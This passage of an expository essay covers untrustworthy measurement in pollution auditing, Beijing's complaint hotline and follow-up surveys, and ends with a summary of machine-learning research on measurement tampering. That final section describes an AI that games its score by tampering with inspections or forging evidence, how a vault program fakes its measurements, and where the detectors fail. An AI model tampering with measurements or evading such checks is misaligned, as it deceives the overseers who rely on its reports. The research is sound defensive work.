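Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation. People breathing the air had apparently not known how bad it was. The false reports had therefore both misled the central government and reduced the share of residents who felt they had a grievance. Surveys taken before and after automation might have shown residents becoming more worried about the air, and official figures would have shown it getting worse, when the only change was that the readings were no longer falsified. An overseer who introduces a better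 measure should expect some bad news and avoid punishing the officials who happen to be in office when it arrives.

Even after monitoring is automated, people can find new ways to influence whoever does it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of pollution control in China that researchers discussed at a conference in May 2026, examines collusive ties that formed after a reform, whereas earlier work had mostly studied ties that already existed. Its evidence covers the procurement of monitoring, under-reporting and enforcement. The study suggests that a reform that removes one conflict of interest may give people a reason to create another.

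### Auditors who worked for the polluter

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the courts tried to improve on government inspections by bringing in private auditors. From 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their air and water pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

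Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers kept the average fee the same but paid each auditor between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings had matched the repeated ones.

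Towards the end, they also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found only 19 per cent.

A cluster of readings just under the limit can be innocent, because a plant that wants to save money will clean its smoke only as much as the law requires. An overseer could not have ruled out this explanation without the back-checks. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly, so the false reports denied clean plants credit as well as protecting dirty ones.

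Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so their honesty depended on who hired them and who might check their work.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation here reflects how much readings normally vary between plants. The drop was mainly in waste water and among the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than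 3 percentage points, which could be chance. An overseer who counted only compliant plants would have missed most of the benefit, because a plant that goes from five times the limit to twice the limit still fails.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since auditors' reported readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. The researchers also explain why each change may depend on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks the readings. If nobody checks the readings, the plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose.

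Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025, India's government issued national rules that assign environmental auditors to audits at random, as Govindarajan explains in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Mongabay-India reports that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that gaps in transparency and the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If a plant can delay or dispute the auditor's fee, random assignment may achieve much less than it did in Gujarat.

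### What makes a measure independent

The same conditions apply to a city that wants to know how many of its flats are damp. If the housing department hires the surveyor, and the surveyor hopes for next year's contract, he or she has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The department can still pay for the survey, provided that somebody else chooses the surveyor and fixes the fee in advance, so that the department can't withhold the money.

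The department should not choose the flats either, because it could send the surveyor to a newly renovated estate. The surveyor also should not visit only flats whose tenants have complained. A random sample avoids both problems and need not be large. If about half the flats are damp, inspecting 400 gives the citywide share to within about 5 percentage points, and comparing two years gives the change to within about 7. A list experiment with 2,000 respondents a year is less precise. China's environment ministry publishes the full list of metered plants so that a local government cannot leave one out.

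An organisation that knows when an inspection is coming can prepare for it. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, even under the new system, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. The back-checks were unannounced, and everybody knew that one reading in five would be repeated, but not which one. If an auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the auditor would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a back-check at all ten. A continuous meter removes the gaps between inspections, but it gives the plant a reason to tamper with the meter every day, so China also points cameras at the equipment.

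Keeping some measurements out of the targets altogether also helps. The back-checks at plants under Gujarat's old system affected nobody's pay, and the researchers did not pass them to the regulator. Auditors had not known they might happen, so they had no reason to prepare. But auditors who had recently seen one at a client's plant reported more accurately at other plants under the old system, so even a check without consequences changes behaviour once people learn of it. A city could judge its housing department on one set of inspections and hold back a small random set to check the first. If the official count of damp flats falls by 30 per cent and the held-back sample shows no change, something is wrong with the official count, even if nobody yet knows what. Machine-learning researchers do something similar with a trusted set, a collection of cases they know nobody has tampered with.

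An automated administrator could undermine these checks if it scheduled the inspections and processed the results. It would know which flats the surveyor was about to visit and could send a repair crew there first. To prevent this, the overseer would have to draw the sample outside the system and get the readings directly from the surveyor.

None of these arrangements helps if the overseer prefers flattering figures. In Gujarat the regulator wanted better audits, and in China the central government wanted to know what its cities were hiding. A government that pays for its own inspections and answers to nobody has no overseer who wants accurate figures, and Goodhart's remark about authorities that ignore manipulation applies to it.

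### Complaints that have no meter

Meters cover only what they are set up to measure, and most complaints are about something else. During Buntaine and colleagues' experiment, other people in China made 271,859 complaints about pollution, but only 5,478, about 2 per cent, were explicitly about violations at the metered plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes and named no source. The meters also track only a few pollutants, so a plant that began releasing a different chemical could poison its neighbours while every reading stayed within the limit.

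Somebody also has to interpret the readings. In the same experiment, the raw data showed 12,596 violations, but the researchers accepted only 5,366 as real. Meters often keep running after a plant stops production, for instance, and then record misleadingly high concentrations. The graduate students who sorted real violations from false ones did not know which group each plant was in. In everyday administration, the person who decides whether a reading is a fault may work for an office that would look bad if the reading were accurate.

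People can also disagree about which measurement matters. Regulators in many countries limit the concentration of a pollutant, but people's health depends on their total exposure. A plant could meet a concentration limit and still do more harm by running longer hours. Buntaine and colleagues therefore checked the flow of gas and water as well, and found no sign that plants were doing this. The limit itself may be too generous, perhaps because industry helped to write it. Duflo and colleagues considered this as a possible reason why so many plants in Gujarat seemed to fall just below the limit, before the back-checks pointed to false reporting.

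An overseer can make the choice of what to measure less arbitrary by starting from the complaints. If tenants mostly write about damp, noise and rude staff, and the city measures damp and noise, it can publish the share of complaints that its measurements cover. If that share is low, even excellent readings may leave out most of what people are unhappy about. Some people never complain, so the overseer would still want doctors and surveyors to suggest what else to look for.

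Some grievances have no physical condition behind them that anyone could inspect. Sen exempts pain from his own argument, because a person who feels pain is in pain, whatever a doctor observes. Being treated with contempt is partly like this. An observer can listen to a recording of a call and judge whether the official was rude, but the caller knows better what it was like to be spoken to that way. The pressures described in earlier sections can still affect what she reports, and no instrument can correct for that.

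Unfair procedure is easier to check, at least in part. An inspector can find out whether an office gave people notice before it cut their benefits, how long they waited for an appeal, and whether an independent official would have decided a random sample of cases the same way. These checks work like the back-checks in Gujarat, but they test whether officials followed the rules, so even a perfect score would not answer a complaint that the rules themselves are unfair.

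Meters are even less able to test objections to a policy's aims. Suppose a city builds a motorway beside a village and keeps the noise below the legal limit. The readings can show that the road is within the limit, but they can't settle a villager's complaint that the city should have built a railway instead. If she stops complaining, sensors can't show whether the city has persuaded her or worn her down. The city has to answer her through argument and elections, and should not count her complaint as resolved because the noise is legal.

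Measuring even a physical problem sometimes requires asking the people affected. A bank record can show that a benefit payment left the government's account, but an overseer may have to phone the recipient to learn whether a middleman took part of it. An inspector who visits on a calm afternoon may miss a smell that comes and goes with the wind, but the person who complained knows whether it came back that night.

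## Asking complainants whether their problem was solved

Some governments therefore phone complainants after closing a case and ask whether the problem is solved. Under complainant-verified resolution, a case counts as solved only when the person who complained confirms it, so an office can't improve its figures just by closing files. But the office may still influence who answers the phone and what they say, and it has a strong reason to try if the answers affect its officials' careers. Officials in Beijing have this incentive because the city phones people who have used its 12345 hotline and ranks local officials partly on their answers.

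### One complaint about rubbish

Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer (2024), in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*, follow one case through the hotline's software. They changed the names, dates and times but kept the intervals between events. At 10:02 one morning, a man they call Mr Wang rang to report that someone had dumped rubbish at a factory gate. The operator chose a category for the complaint from a fixed list and sent it to the district, which passed it to the town responsible. It appeared on the town's screens at 10:07, and the town accepted it at 10:11. The next day, town officials inspected the site. Village staff cleared the rubbish and began watching the site more closely.

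The local office then phoned Mr Wang with the result and recorded the call. At 1 minute 36 seconds into the recording, he said he was satisfied, and five seconds later he said he was very satisfied. The office attached the recording to the case file, where a hotline employee checked it against the town's report. Finally, another hotline employee rang Mr Wang and asked him, from a script, whether the department had contacted him, whether the problem was solved and how satisfied he was.

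Only the second question is about whether the rubbish was removed. An office can contact everyone without fixing anything, and people may be satisfied because somebody was kind to them. Sixth Tone's *When China's Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down* describes hotline call centres in two northern Chinese cities between 2015 and 2017. The operators had no power to solve problems themselves, but they had to listen patiently to callers who raised matters beyond the hotline's reach and reassure them. A manager summed up their protocol as "let callers hear you smile", and he thought that a private contractor's staff did this better than busy civil servants had. He may well be right, and doing it better would raise satisfaction scores even if the rubbish was never removed.

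The local office's own call can help or harm. If Mr Wang had said that half the rubbish was still there, the town could have sent the lorry back before the city rang him. But the call also lets the town find out which complainants are likely to rate it badly, and plead with them or pressure them before the city rings. Mr Wang may have moved from "satisfied" to "very satisfied" five seconds later on his own, or the official may have prompted him. The time stamps don't show which, though anyone who listened to the recording could probably tell.

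### How the answers affect officials

Beijing evaluates its offices on their rates of response, resolution and satisfaction, according to the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2025). A member of the hotline's staff told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues in September 2021 that a timely response counted for 20 per cent of the score on ordinary requests and 40 per cent on requests about the pandemic. Satisfaction counted for 20 per cent on pandemic requests, which leaves 40 per cent for resolution. A town that responded on time and left every caller satisfied could therefore earn 60 per cent of the marks on pandemic requests without solving any problems.

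Each month Beijing's Party secretary names the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked of the city's 343 streets and towns. District leaders do not want their own streets and towns at the bottom. One street's Party secretary had to explain a low ranking in six separate interviews within a week. Hotline staff said that many scores differed by only a few decimal points. In a town with about 600 cases a month, each dissatisfied caller lowers the satisfaction rate by a sixth of a percentage point, or by more if the city reaches only some of the callers. Officials may therefore send a repair crew back, or make an awkward phone call, for the sake of one person's answer.

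This pressure has probably led to many repairs. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes how departments used to pass complaints to one another. In 2017 a woman rang the hotline repeatedly about a blocked storm drain outside her building. For two weeks a city bureau and the local government each said the drain was the other's job, and they cleared it only after her story spread on social media. Since 2019 the software has assigned such cases to several offices at once, and a delay lowers the rates of all of them. At one meeting Li and colleagues observed, a street director put the live scores on a screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that his missing inspection report was lowering the street's scores. According to city data, offices solved 42 per cent of multi-agency cases through joint handling in 2017 and 78 per cent in 2022.

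The software can check whether an office accepted a case and met the deadline, which Li and colleagues call "algorithmic verification". It doesn't check whether the problem itself, such as a faulty drain, was fixed. For that, the city relies on the office's report and the caller's answer.

### What Beijing's figures show

In December 2024 Shen Binhua, head of the city agency responsible for the hotline, said that since the reform began in 2019 the resolution rate had risen from 53 to 97 per cent and the satisfaction rate from 65 to 97.3 per cent (Online News Center of Beijing Forum on SRPC, *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance*, 2024). The latest official figures are slightly higher.

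| | Requests | Resolution rate | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reform, 2019 | | 53.1% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | 24.195 million | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| 2025 | 25.802 million | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The first row comes from 世界新聞網's *對市民訴求快速響應 北京接訴即辦 滿意提升至97.7%* (2026), a newspaper report on the city's forum about the hotline, and the second from Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). The third comes from 北京市政务服务和数据管理局's *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (2026), the city agency's annual report. All three rows are the city's claims about its own work. Even Global Times' *Beijing’s 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance* (2026), an admiring article in a state newspaper, attributes the rates to "official figures".

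Requests to Beijing's hotline rose by 12.9 per cent in 2024 and 6.6 per cent in 2025, but the rise is weak evidence about conditions in the city. Many ticketing and travel companies are registered in Beijing, so people all over China complain about them to its hotline. In 2025 requests about online platforms of all kinds rose by 1.609 million, while the total rose by 1.607 million. The number of other requests therefore barely changed.

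The two rates are more informative when compared. In 2019, 64.6 per cent were satisfied but only 53.1 per cent said their problem was solved. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11.5 per cent of them, or about a quarter of those with an unsolved problem, were satisfied anyway. Some may have accepted a true explanation that there was nothing to fix, like the customer whose high water bill was correct. Others may have liked the operator. By 2025 the gap had shrunk to 0.4 percentage points. It could have shrunk because offices had learned to solve nearly every problem, because callers had come to give the same polite answer to both questions, or because offices had learned to ask for that answer.

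It is also unclear which cases the rates cover. The hotline's staff answered 16.414 million of the 2025 requests themselves and sent the other 9.388 million (36.4 per cent) to an office. Direct answers rose by 25.2 per cent and dispatched cases fell by 15.3 per cent, partly because the city stopped counting cases that certain companies handle under a fast-track arrangement. Including direct answers could raise the resolution rate, because telling someone a registry office's opening hours is much easier than mending a roof. Suppose offices solve 80 of 100 dispatched cases. If the city also counts 300 simple questions that its operators answered correctly, the rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent without any further repairs. The annual report's text does not give the number of people the city asked or the number who answered.

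The response rate is even less useful. *1.5億次“有求必應”解碼大城善治*, a Xinhua report reposted by 中評社, says the rate stayed at 100 per cent throughout the reform's first six years, so it can't be used to tell a good year from a bad one or to compare streets.

Some local governments also set targets for these rates. In 2023 a sub-district of Shanghai planned a hundred-day campaign to help its district rank in the city's top six. 塘桥街道办事处's *塘桥街道 12345市民服务热线绩效提升“百日攻坚行动”方案* (2023) sets targets of at least 97 per cent for "actual resolution" and 93 per cent for satisfaction. It also says that the share "actually resolved" should be at least 80 per cent, which suggests that the 97 per cent target covers some cases that this narrower measure leaves out. Targets like these may get more pavements mended. But if the sub-district had then reported 97.2 per cent, an overseer would have had reason to check whether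 the figure had been adjusted to meet the target, as with the smoke readings that auditors in Gujarat placed just under the legal limit.

### What officials told researchers

Li and colleagues warn that officials may prefer quick fixes, which close a case within the usual seven-day limit but leave its cause in place. They base this warning on earlier research into performance targets and did not measure how often this happens in Beijing. The follow-up call may not reveal such fixes. For example, if a crew pumps out a flooded underpass but leaves the drain blocked, a complainant whom the city calls that week can truthfully say the water is gone, even though the underpass will flood again in the next heavy rain.

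Callers sometimes dispute that an office has solved their problem. A department head at the hotline centre told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that officials class such disputes as "unreasonable requests", along with some mediation cases and demands that conflict with policy, such as objections to school admissions or to the demolition of illegal buildings. Some of these callers are surely wrong, and local officials complain that they have to investigate and write a report every time. But the follow-up call should find people who say the rubbish is still there, and if officials can label that answer unreasonable, the office is again judging its own work.

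If the city left out cases labelled unreasonable, its published resolution rates could change a lot. Suppose 9,000 callers confirm that an office solved their problem and 1,000 deny it, so the resolution rate is 90 per cent. Removing 800 of the 1,000 as unreasonable raises it to 97.8 per cent. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues don't say that Beijing does this, and they report that local offices have to deal with every request the hotline forwards. An overseer would need to see any rule for excluding cases and the number of cases it removes.

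High scores for street offices are also poor evidence about decisions made above them. In the past decade the city has demolished a lot of housing, most of it occupied by migrants. When someone who lost her home this way complains, the street office can't reverse the policy. It may still get a bad mark for failing to satisfy her, and the people who chose the policy aren't marked. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues conclude that the system holds frontline officials responsible while shielding the central government from accountability.

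The city also circulates a daily report that ranks the ten streets and towns with the most requests, showing those that have moved up in red and those that have moved down in green. An official in a township that had ranked among the top ten said its Party secretary had to attend meetings with district and city departments, including the discipline inspectors. He also said that solving one person's grievance often brings more complaints from others, as pavement repairs did in Buenos Aires. The daily report therefore conflicts with the three rates, because the resolution rate rewards his township for solving the first grievance while the report counts the resulting complaints against it.

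Callers might reasonably worry about who knows they called. The local office usually gets the caller's surname and phone number. Officials described this as fairly anonymous, but Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that officials can find out more if they wish. The hotline's system can also show whether the household complains often and whether the caller belongs to a "special population", such as people with drug or mental health problems. When a caller accuses local officials, the city can withhold personal details from the district because of the risk of retaliation, which researchers have often reported in China's older petition system.

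Neither study describes an office that pressed hotline callers for good ratings, but this is weak evidence either way because neither study was likely to find one. Li and colleagues list 42 interviewees, all officials, community workers or hotline staff, though the article also quotes a satisfied resident. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues likewise interviewed people inside the government. Officials who pressure callers have little reason to tell a researcher, and the callers were not among the interviewees.

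Both teams also had ties to the city. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues conducted their interviews as part of a project commissioned by the hotline's parent agency, and one of the three researchers works at the Central Party School. The agency supplied the screenshots of Mr Wang's case and is unlikely to have chosen a failure. Li and colleagues describe themselves as insiders who attended meetings by invitation, and Li Wenzhao praised the reform at the city's own forum in 2024. Outsiders would probably never have seen a case file or a meeting about rankings. The ties are a reason for more caution about the successes, but they also make the unflattering details, such as the six interviews in a week, more believable, since neither team had an obvious reason to invent them.

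According to Li and colleagues, people flooded the hotline in the autumn of 2022 with calls about temporary lockdowns and access to medical care, problems that street-level officials could not solve. The same article puts the city's overall resolution rate at 97 per cent by the end of that year. These statements could both be true if those calls were a small part of the year's total, if the city counted them separately, or if it rang people after the restrictions ended, when they could honestly say that the problem was over. The resolution rate does not show that someone who could not reach a hospital in November had gone without help when she needed it.

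### People who do not answer

A survey covers only the complainants who answer it, even if they all answer honestly. Suppose a city closes 10,000 cases and reaches 3,000 of the complainants, of whom 2,700 say they are satisfied. The city announces that 90 per cent are satisfied. The true share among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of the other 7,000 are satisfied, to 97 per cent, if all of them are.

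More generally, if the city reaches a share *r* of complainants and a share *s* of those are satisfied, then

*rs* ≤ share of all complainants who are satisfied ≤ *rs* + (1 − *r*)

The economist Charles Manski showed how to draw conclusions from incomplete data using bounds like these, which assume nothing about the missing answers. The bounds are 1 − *r* apart, so the gap depends only on the share of complainants the city failed to reach. Reaching 30,000 people out of 100,000 leaves the same 70-point gap as reaching 3,000 out of 10,000. Beijing's 97.7 per cent would guarantee that at least 90 per cent of all complainants were satisfied only if the city had reached at least 92 per cent of them.

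The extremes are unlikely. Many people miss a call because they are at work, and their views may be much like everyone else's. But others may not answer because they have given up on the office, or because their street lamp now works and they see no need to talk. So the direction of the error is hard to guess, and it can change when officials start to care about the score.

Reported satisfaction can rise even when the response rate is steady and no more complainants are satisfied. Suppose that in each of two years, 5,000 of 10,000 complainants are satisfied. In the first year the city gets responses from 30 per cent of the satisfied and 30 per cent of the dissatisfied, and reports 50 per cent satisfaction. In the second year local offices persuade many unhappy callers to decline the follow-up, and the city gets responses from half of the satisfied but only a tenth of the dissatisfied. The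 total is 3,000 responses in both years, but 2,500 of the second year's are from satisfied people, so the city reports 83 per cent satisfaction although only half of all complainants are satisfied.

Beijing's practice is only partly visible. On one day in February 2019 the hotline received close to 12,000 calls, and its staff made 2,160 follow-up calls. These figures don't give a contact rate, because many callers only wanted information and the follow-ups concerned earlier cases. *12345热线* (余 2024) reports that Qingdao, a port city in Shandong province, tries to follow up every case unless the caller has said no follow-up is needed or has already left a rating online. Its resolution and satisfaction rates have long been above 95 per cent. Trying to reach everyone is better than letting somebody choose whom to ring, but the exception for callers who say they don't need a follow-up is a weak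 point if the local office records who wanted one.

A city can narrow the range cheaply by trying hard to reach a small sample of the people it missed. In the first example, it could pick 400 of the 7,000 at random, ring them in the evening, and visit those who don't answer. If it gets answers from 360, of whom 180 are satisfied, then between 45 and 55 per cent of the 400 are satisfied, depending on the 40 it never reached. If the 7,000 are like the 400, the share for all 10,000 is between 58.5 and 65.5 per cent. Allowing for chance in drawing the sample widens this to roughly 55 to 69 per cent. The follow-up cuts the range from 70 points to 14 and shows that the published 90 per cent was far too high.

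### Who asks, and what happens after a "no"

FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting potholes and similar problems, emails people about four weeks after they file a report to ask whether the problem has been fixed. The charity mySociety runs the site, so the question doesn't come from the council responsible for the repair. The question is about the problem itself, not how the person feels, and the delay gives a poor repair time to fail. But the email is easy to ignore, and the users who return to mark a repair are unusually active, so they don't represent everyone who reports a problem.

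Beijing's follow-up questions produce a score. Since 2022, a call centre for CPGRAMS, the Indian central government's complaints portal, has phoned people after departments close their cases, and those who are dissatisfied can also appeal to a more senior officer. An appeal may correct a wrongly closed case, which a satisfaction rate alone does not do. Overseers can also use the share of appeals in which the senior officer changes the result as a second measure.

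That figure can also mislead, because a department whose senior officers reject every appeal will look as if it had decided every case correctly the first time. People who have waited weeks may also lack the patience to appeal, particularly if they expect the officer's colleagues to defend him. As with hearings, an independent reviewer should therefore reopen a random sample of cases, including some where nobody appealed. If she would have changed 20 per cent of the decisions and the department changed 2 per cent, the department's own reviews are probably too lenient.

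In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and lenders to the companies and records what happened in a public database. Until April 2017, consumers could dispute a company's response, and a column in the database showed whether they had. About a fifth did. The bureau then ended the option, so the column has no answers for later complaints. It has since invited consumers to give feedback on companies' responses in other ways, but has not added their answers to the database.

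A dispute never proved that the company was wrong, because a borrower may object to a correct decision and some people dispute everything. But if customers of one bank disputed 30 per cent of its responses and customers of a similar bank disputed 10 per cent, that was a reason to look at the first bank's files. The database still shows whether a company closed a complaint with money or only with an explanation, but outsiders can no longer see which explanations consumers rejected. Anyone who plots the recorded disputes over time will see them stop in 2017, and could mistake this for good news if they don't know about the change.

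### Phoning farmers in Telangana

None of these cases shows whether phoning people makes officials do their jobs better, because nobody ran the same office with and without the calls. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus, Sandip Sukhtankar and Jeffrey Weaver tested this in the Indian state of Telangana, on a programme that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned that calls to farmers would measure how well they delivered the payments. The number of farmers who did not receive their money was 7.8 per cent lower in those areas. The monitoring cost 3.6 cents for every additional dollar that reached a farmer.

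The improvement was modest. If 1,700 of every 10,000 farmers would otherwise have gone unpaid, a 7.8 per cent cut means that about 133 of them were paid and 1,567 were not. The calls were still excellent value because each cost very little compared with a payment.

For an overseer, the experiment is better evidence than Beijing's rising rates, even though its effect is much smaller. The experiment randomly selected which officials would expect the calls, so better weather or richer districts are unlikely to explain the difference. Callers could also start from a list of farmers entitled to money, which includes people who would never have complained. They could ask whether the money had come, which farmers are likely to remember and have little reason to misreport out of politeness.

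The result may not carry over to every service. A farmer knows whether she got a payment, but a tenant may not know whether the crew treated the cause of the damp or painted over it. The calls were also new to officials in Telangana. After six years of monthly rankings, they might have learned which farmers were likely to get a call, or started telling farmers what to say.

### Designing the follow-up call

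These cases suggest that the local office should still call the complainant, which is useful for arranging a second visit, but that its call should not count towards the score. For the score, someone outside the office should choose whom to call and record the answers, and the office should not know in advance who will be chosen. In Beijing the city does this for its streets and towns. It has good reason to want the truth about them, but less reason to want it about its own overall rate, which it presents to visitors from dozens of countries. A national auditor judging the city would need to make some calls of her own.

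The caller should also agree to the wording of the complaint at the start. Operators in Beijing edit an automatic transcript into a work order, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024), and software now drafts some orders. If Mr Wang says lorries dump rubbish at the gate every week and the order reads "rubbish at factory gate", one clean-up fulfils the order even if the dumping continues. The operator could read the order back to him in a few seconds. Whoever makes the follow-up call can then quote his description and ask whether the dumping has stopped, before asking how he feels about the office. Calling a small random sample of complainants again a month later would reveal repairs that did not last.

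The city should publish how many cases it closed, how many people it tried to reach, how many answered, and how many of those said the problem was solved. In the earlier example, "2,700 of 10,000 confirmed satisfied, 300 dissatisfied, 7,000 unknown" is a less attractive headline than "90 per cent satisfied", but it shows how many outcomes are unknown. It is better to report the unknown cases separately and sample them, as above, because counting them as failures would be unfair to offices whose residents work night shifts and would tempt offices to badger people into answering. Disputed cases should also stay in the figures under their own heading, and someone outside the office should decide which disputes are unreasonable.

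Complainants can't check everything, so inspectors should visit a random sample of the cases that callers confirmed. If they visit 200 sites where callers said the rubbish had gone and find fresh rubbish at 30, the city's fixes often don't last. If they find that the original rubbish was never cleared, callers have been giving polite or frightened answers. Beijing has already set a standard that inspectors can check by looking, in one of its campaigns on common complaints. The last step of its 2021 plan for missing and broken street lamps was "work completed, shining lamps", in Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues' translation, which anyone can check after dark without asking residents how they feel.

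Inspections also help where offices are assessed on how well they handled each case, but not on whether similar problems became less common. A July 2026 People's Daily article describes this weakness in some places. An office that clears rubbish from the same gate every week can record 52 satisfied callers a year. According to the article, too few places score offices on whether similar complaints fall. But complaints can fall for any of the reasons in the accounting model, so a regular count of dumped rubbish at randomly chosen sites would be a safer measure.

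Beijing's callback robot asks complainants about all three rates, and a robot could make it affordable to ring everyone. Some people may be franker with a machine, while others may hang up or suspect that it records their names for the local office. The city can test this by randomly assigning complainants to a robot or a person, then sending inspectors to check a sample of cases from both groups. The better method is the one whose answers more closely match the inspectors' findings, even if it produces a lower satisfaction rate. If an automated system dispatches the repairs, that system should not also run the calls or the inspections.

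## Measurement tampering and user manipulation in machine learning

An automated administrator that dispatches repairs and also phones the complainants can raise its score by making repairs or by interfering with the calls. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem in experiments where they knew which successes were real. At first they used computer code to measure success. Later work relied on a person pressing a thumbs-up button, which is closer to a satisfaction survey.

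### A diamond in a vault

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an overseer who has several measurements of one outcome. She knows that nobody has tampered with the measurements in some cases, called the trusted set, but she doesn't know this about the rest, the untrusted set. If every measurement in an untrusted case is positive, she has to tell whether the outcome occurred or somebody made it look that way, without ever learning the right answer for any untrusted case.

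One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs about a vault, which is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. In each program, a protector and then a robber do something to the vault. The program then takes three measurements: whether anything in the vault has a shine of 5, whether anything has a hardness of 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. A real diamond passes all three tests.

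If the robber simply takes the diamond, all three measurements are negative. But in one example the protector first adds a rock as hard as a diamond, then rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a shine of 5 and prints "Diamond". All three measurements then stay positive when the robber takes the diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive.

They built the programs from templates. Trusted programs used only 29 easy templates, which never lead to a fake positive, while untrusted ones could also use 76 harder templates. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones:

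| Measurements in the untrusted programs | Diamond still there? | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Yes | 8,000 |
| All positive | No | 2,000 |
| Some positive, some negative | Almost never | 3,000 |
| All negative | Almost never | 7,000 |

An overseer who trusted the measurements would report 10,000 safe diamonds, and 2,000 of them would be missing.

### How the detectors work

The researchers first trained a small language model to read a program and predict its measurements. To do this well, the model probably has to infer what is in the vault, so that information may be in the numbers it computes along the way. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find that information from those numbers.

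The problem with training a probe only on trusted programs is that "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are always true together in those programs, so the probe can learn either one and do equally well.

The most successful method on most of the datasets uses the 3,000 programs whose measurements gave mixed results. If the vault prints "Diamond" but contains nothing hard enough to be one, something has interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained a probe to separate these programs from the trusted ones, hoping it would learn to recognise interference even in programs where the interference had succeeded completely.

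The method requires that tampering sometimes fails. Suppose somebody tampers with three measurements separately, and each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success. All three succeed 51 per cent of the time (0.8³) and the results are mixed 48 per cent of the time, so partly failed attempts are nearly as common as fully successful ones. If a single action changes all three measurements at once, there are no mixed results for the method to learn from.

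Roger and colleagues also tried a "dirtiness" probe, which separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the hunch that fakes look stranger than real successes. Another method removes from the model's internal numbers the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs, so the probe has to rely on something else. Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model on every individual measurement but leaves out the overall verdict for untrusted programs whose measurements were all positive, because that verdict may be false.

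### How good the scores are

The researchers scored each method by the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the vault programs, the probe for botched tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the method probably works for a different reason than its designers had in mind.

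According to the paper's text, no method comes close to a probe trained on the right answers, but its summary table lists four that do. The error rates implied by a score of 0.93 are more useful to an overseer. If the ratings of real and fake positives form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score that lets through only 5 per cent of the fakes will also flag about a third of the real successes. Among the 10,000 all-positive programs, it would catch 1,900 of the 2,000 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,600 real diamonds. That is too many errors to justify dismissing anyone, but the list would be useful to inspectors because about 42 per cent of the flagged cases would be fake, compared with 20 per cent of a random sample.

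The methods did worse on the other three datasets. One contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target and an auditor who checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions. In some stories, the AI forges the evidence. The probe for botched tampering again did best but was far from perfect. Some methods that relied on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate forged profits above real ones. On a convoluted dataset about edited texts, the same probe did moderately better than the simplest methods.

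The task in the last dataset is to determine whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. No new method beat the simplest ones there, possibly because a program that fails some tests usually just has a bug, so mixed results are poor evidence of tampering. This dataset is closest to a problem that programmers already face, while Roger and colleagues consider the vault their least realistic. None of the datasets included deliberate attempts to fool the detectors either, so the high scores on the vault are weak evidence of how well the methods would work in practice.

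### Getting a model to report what it knows

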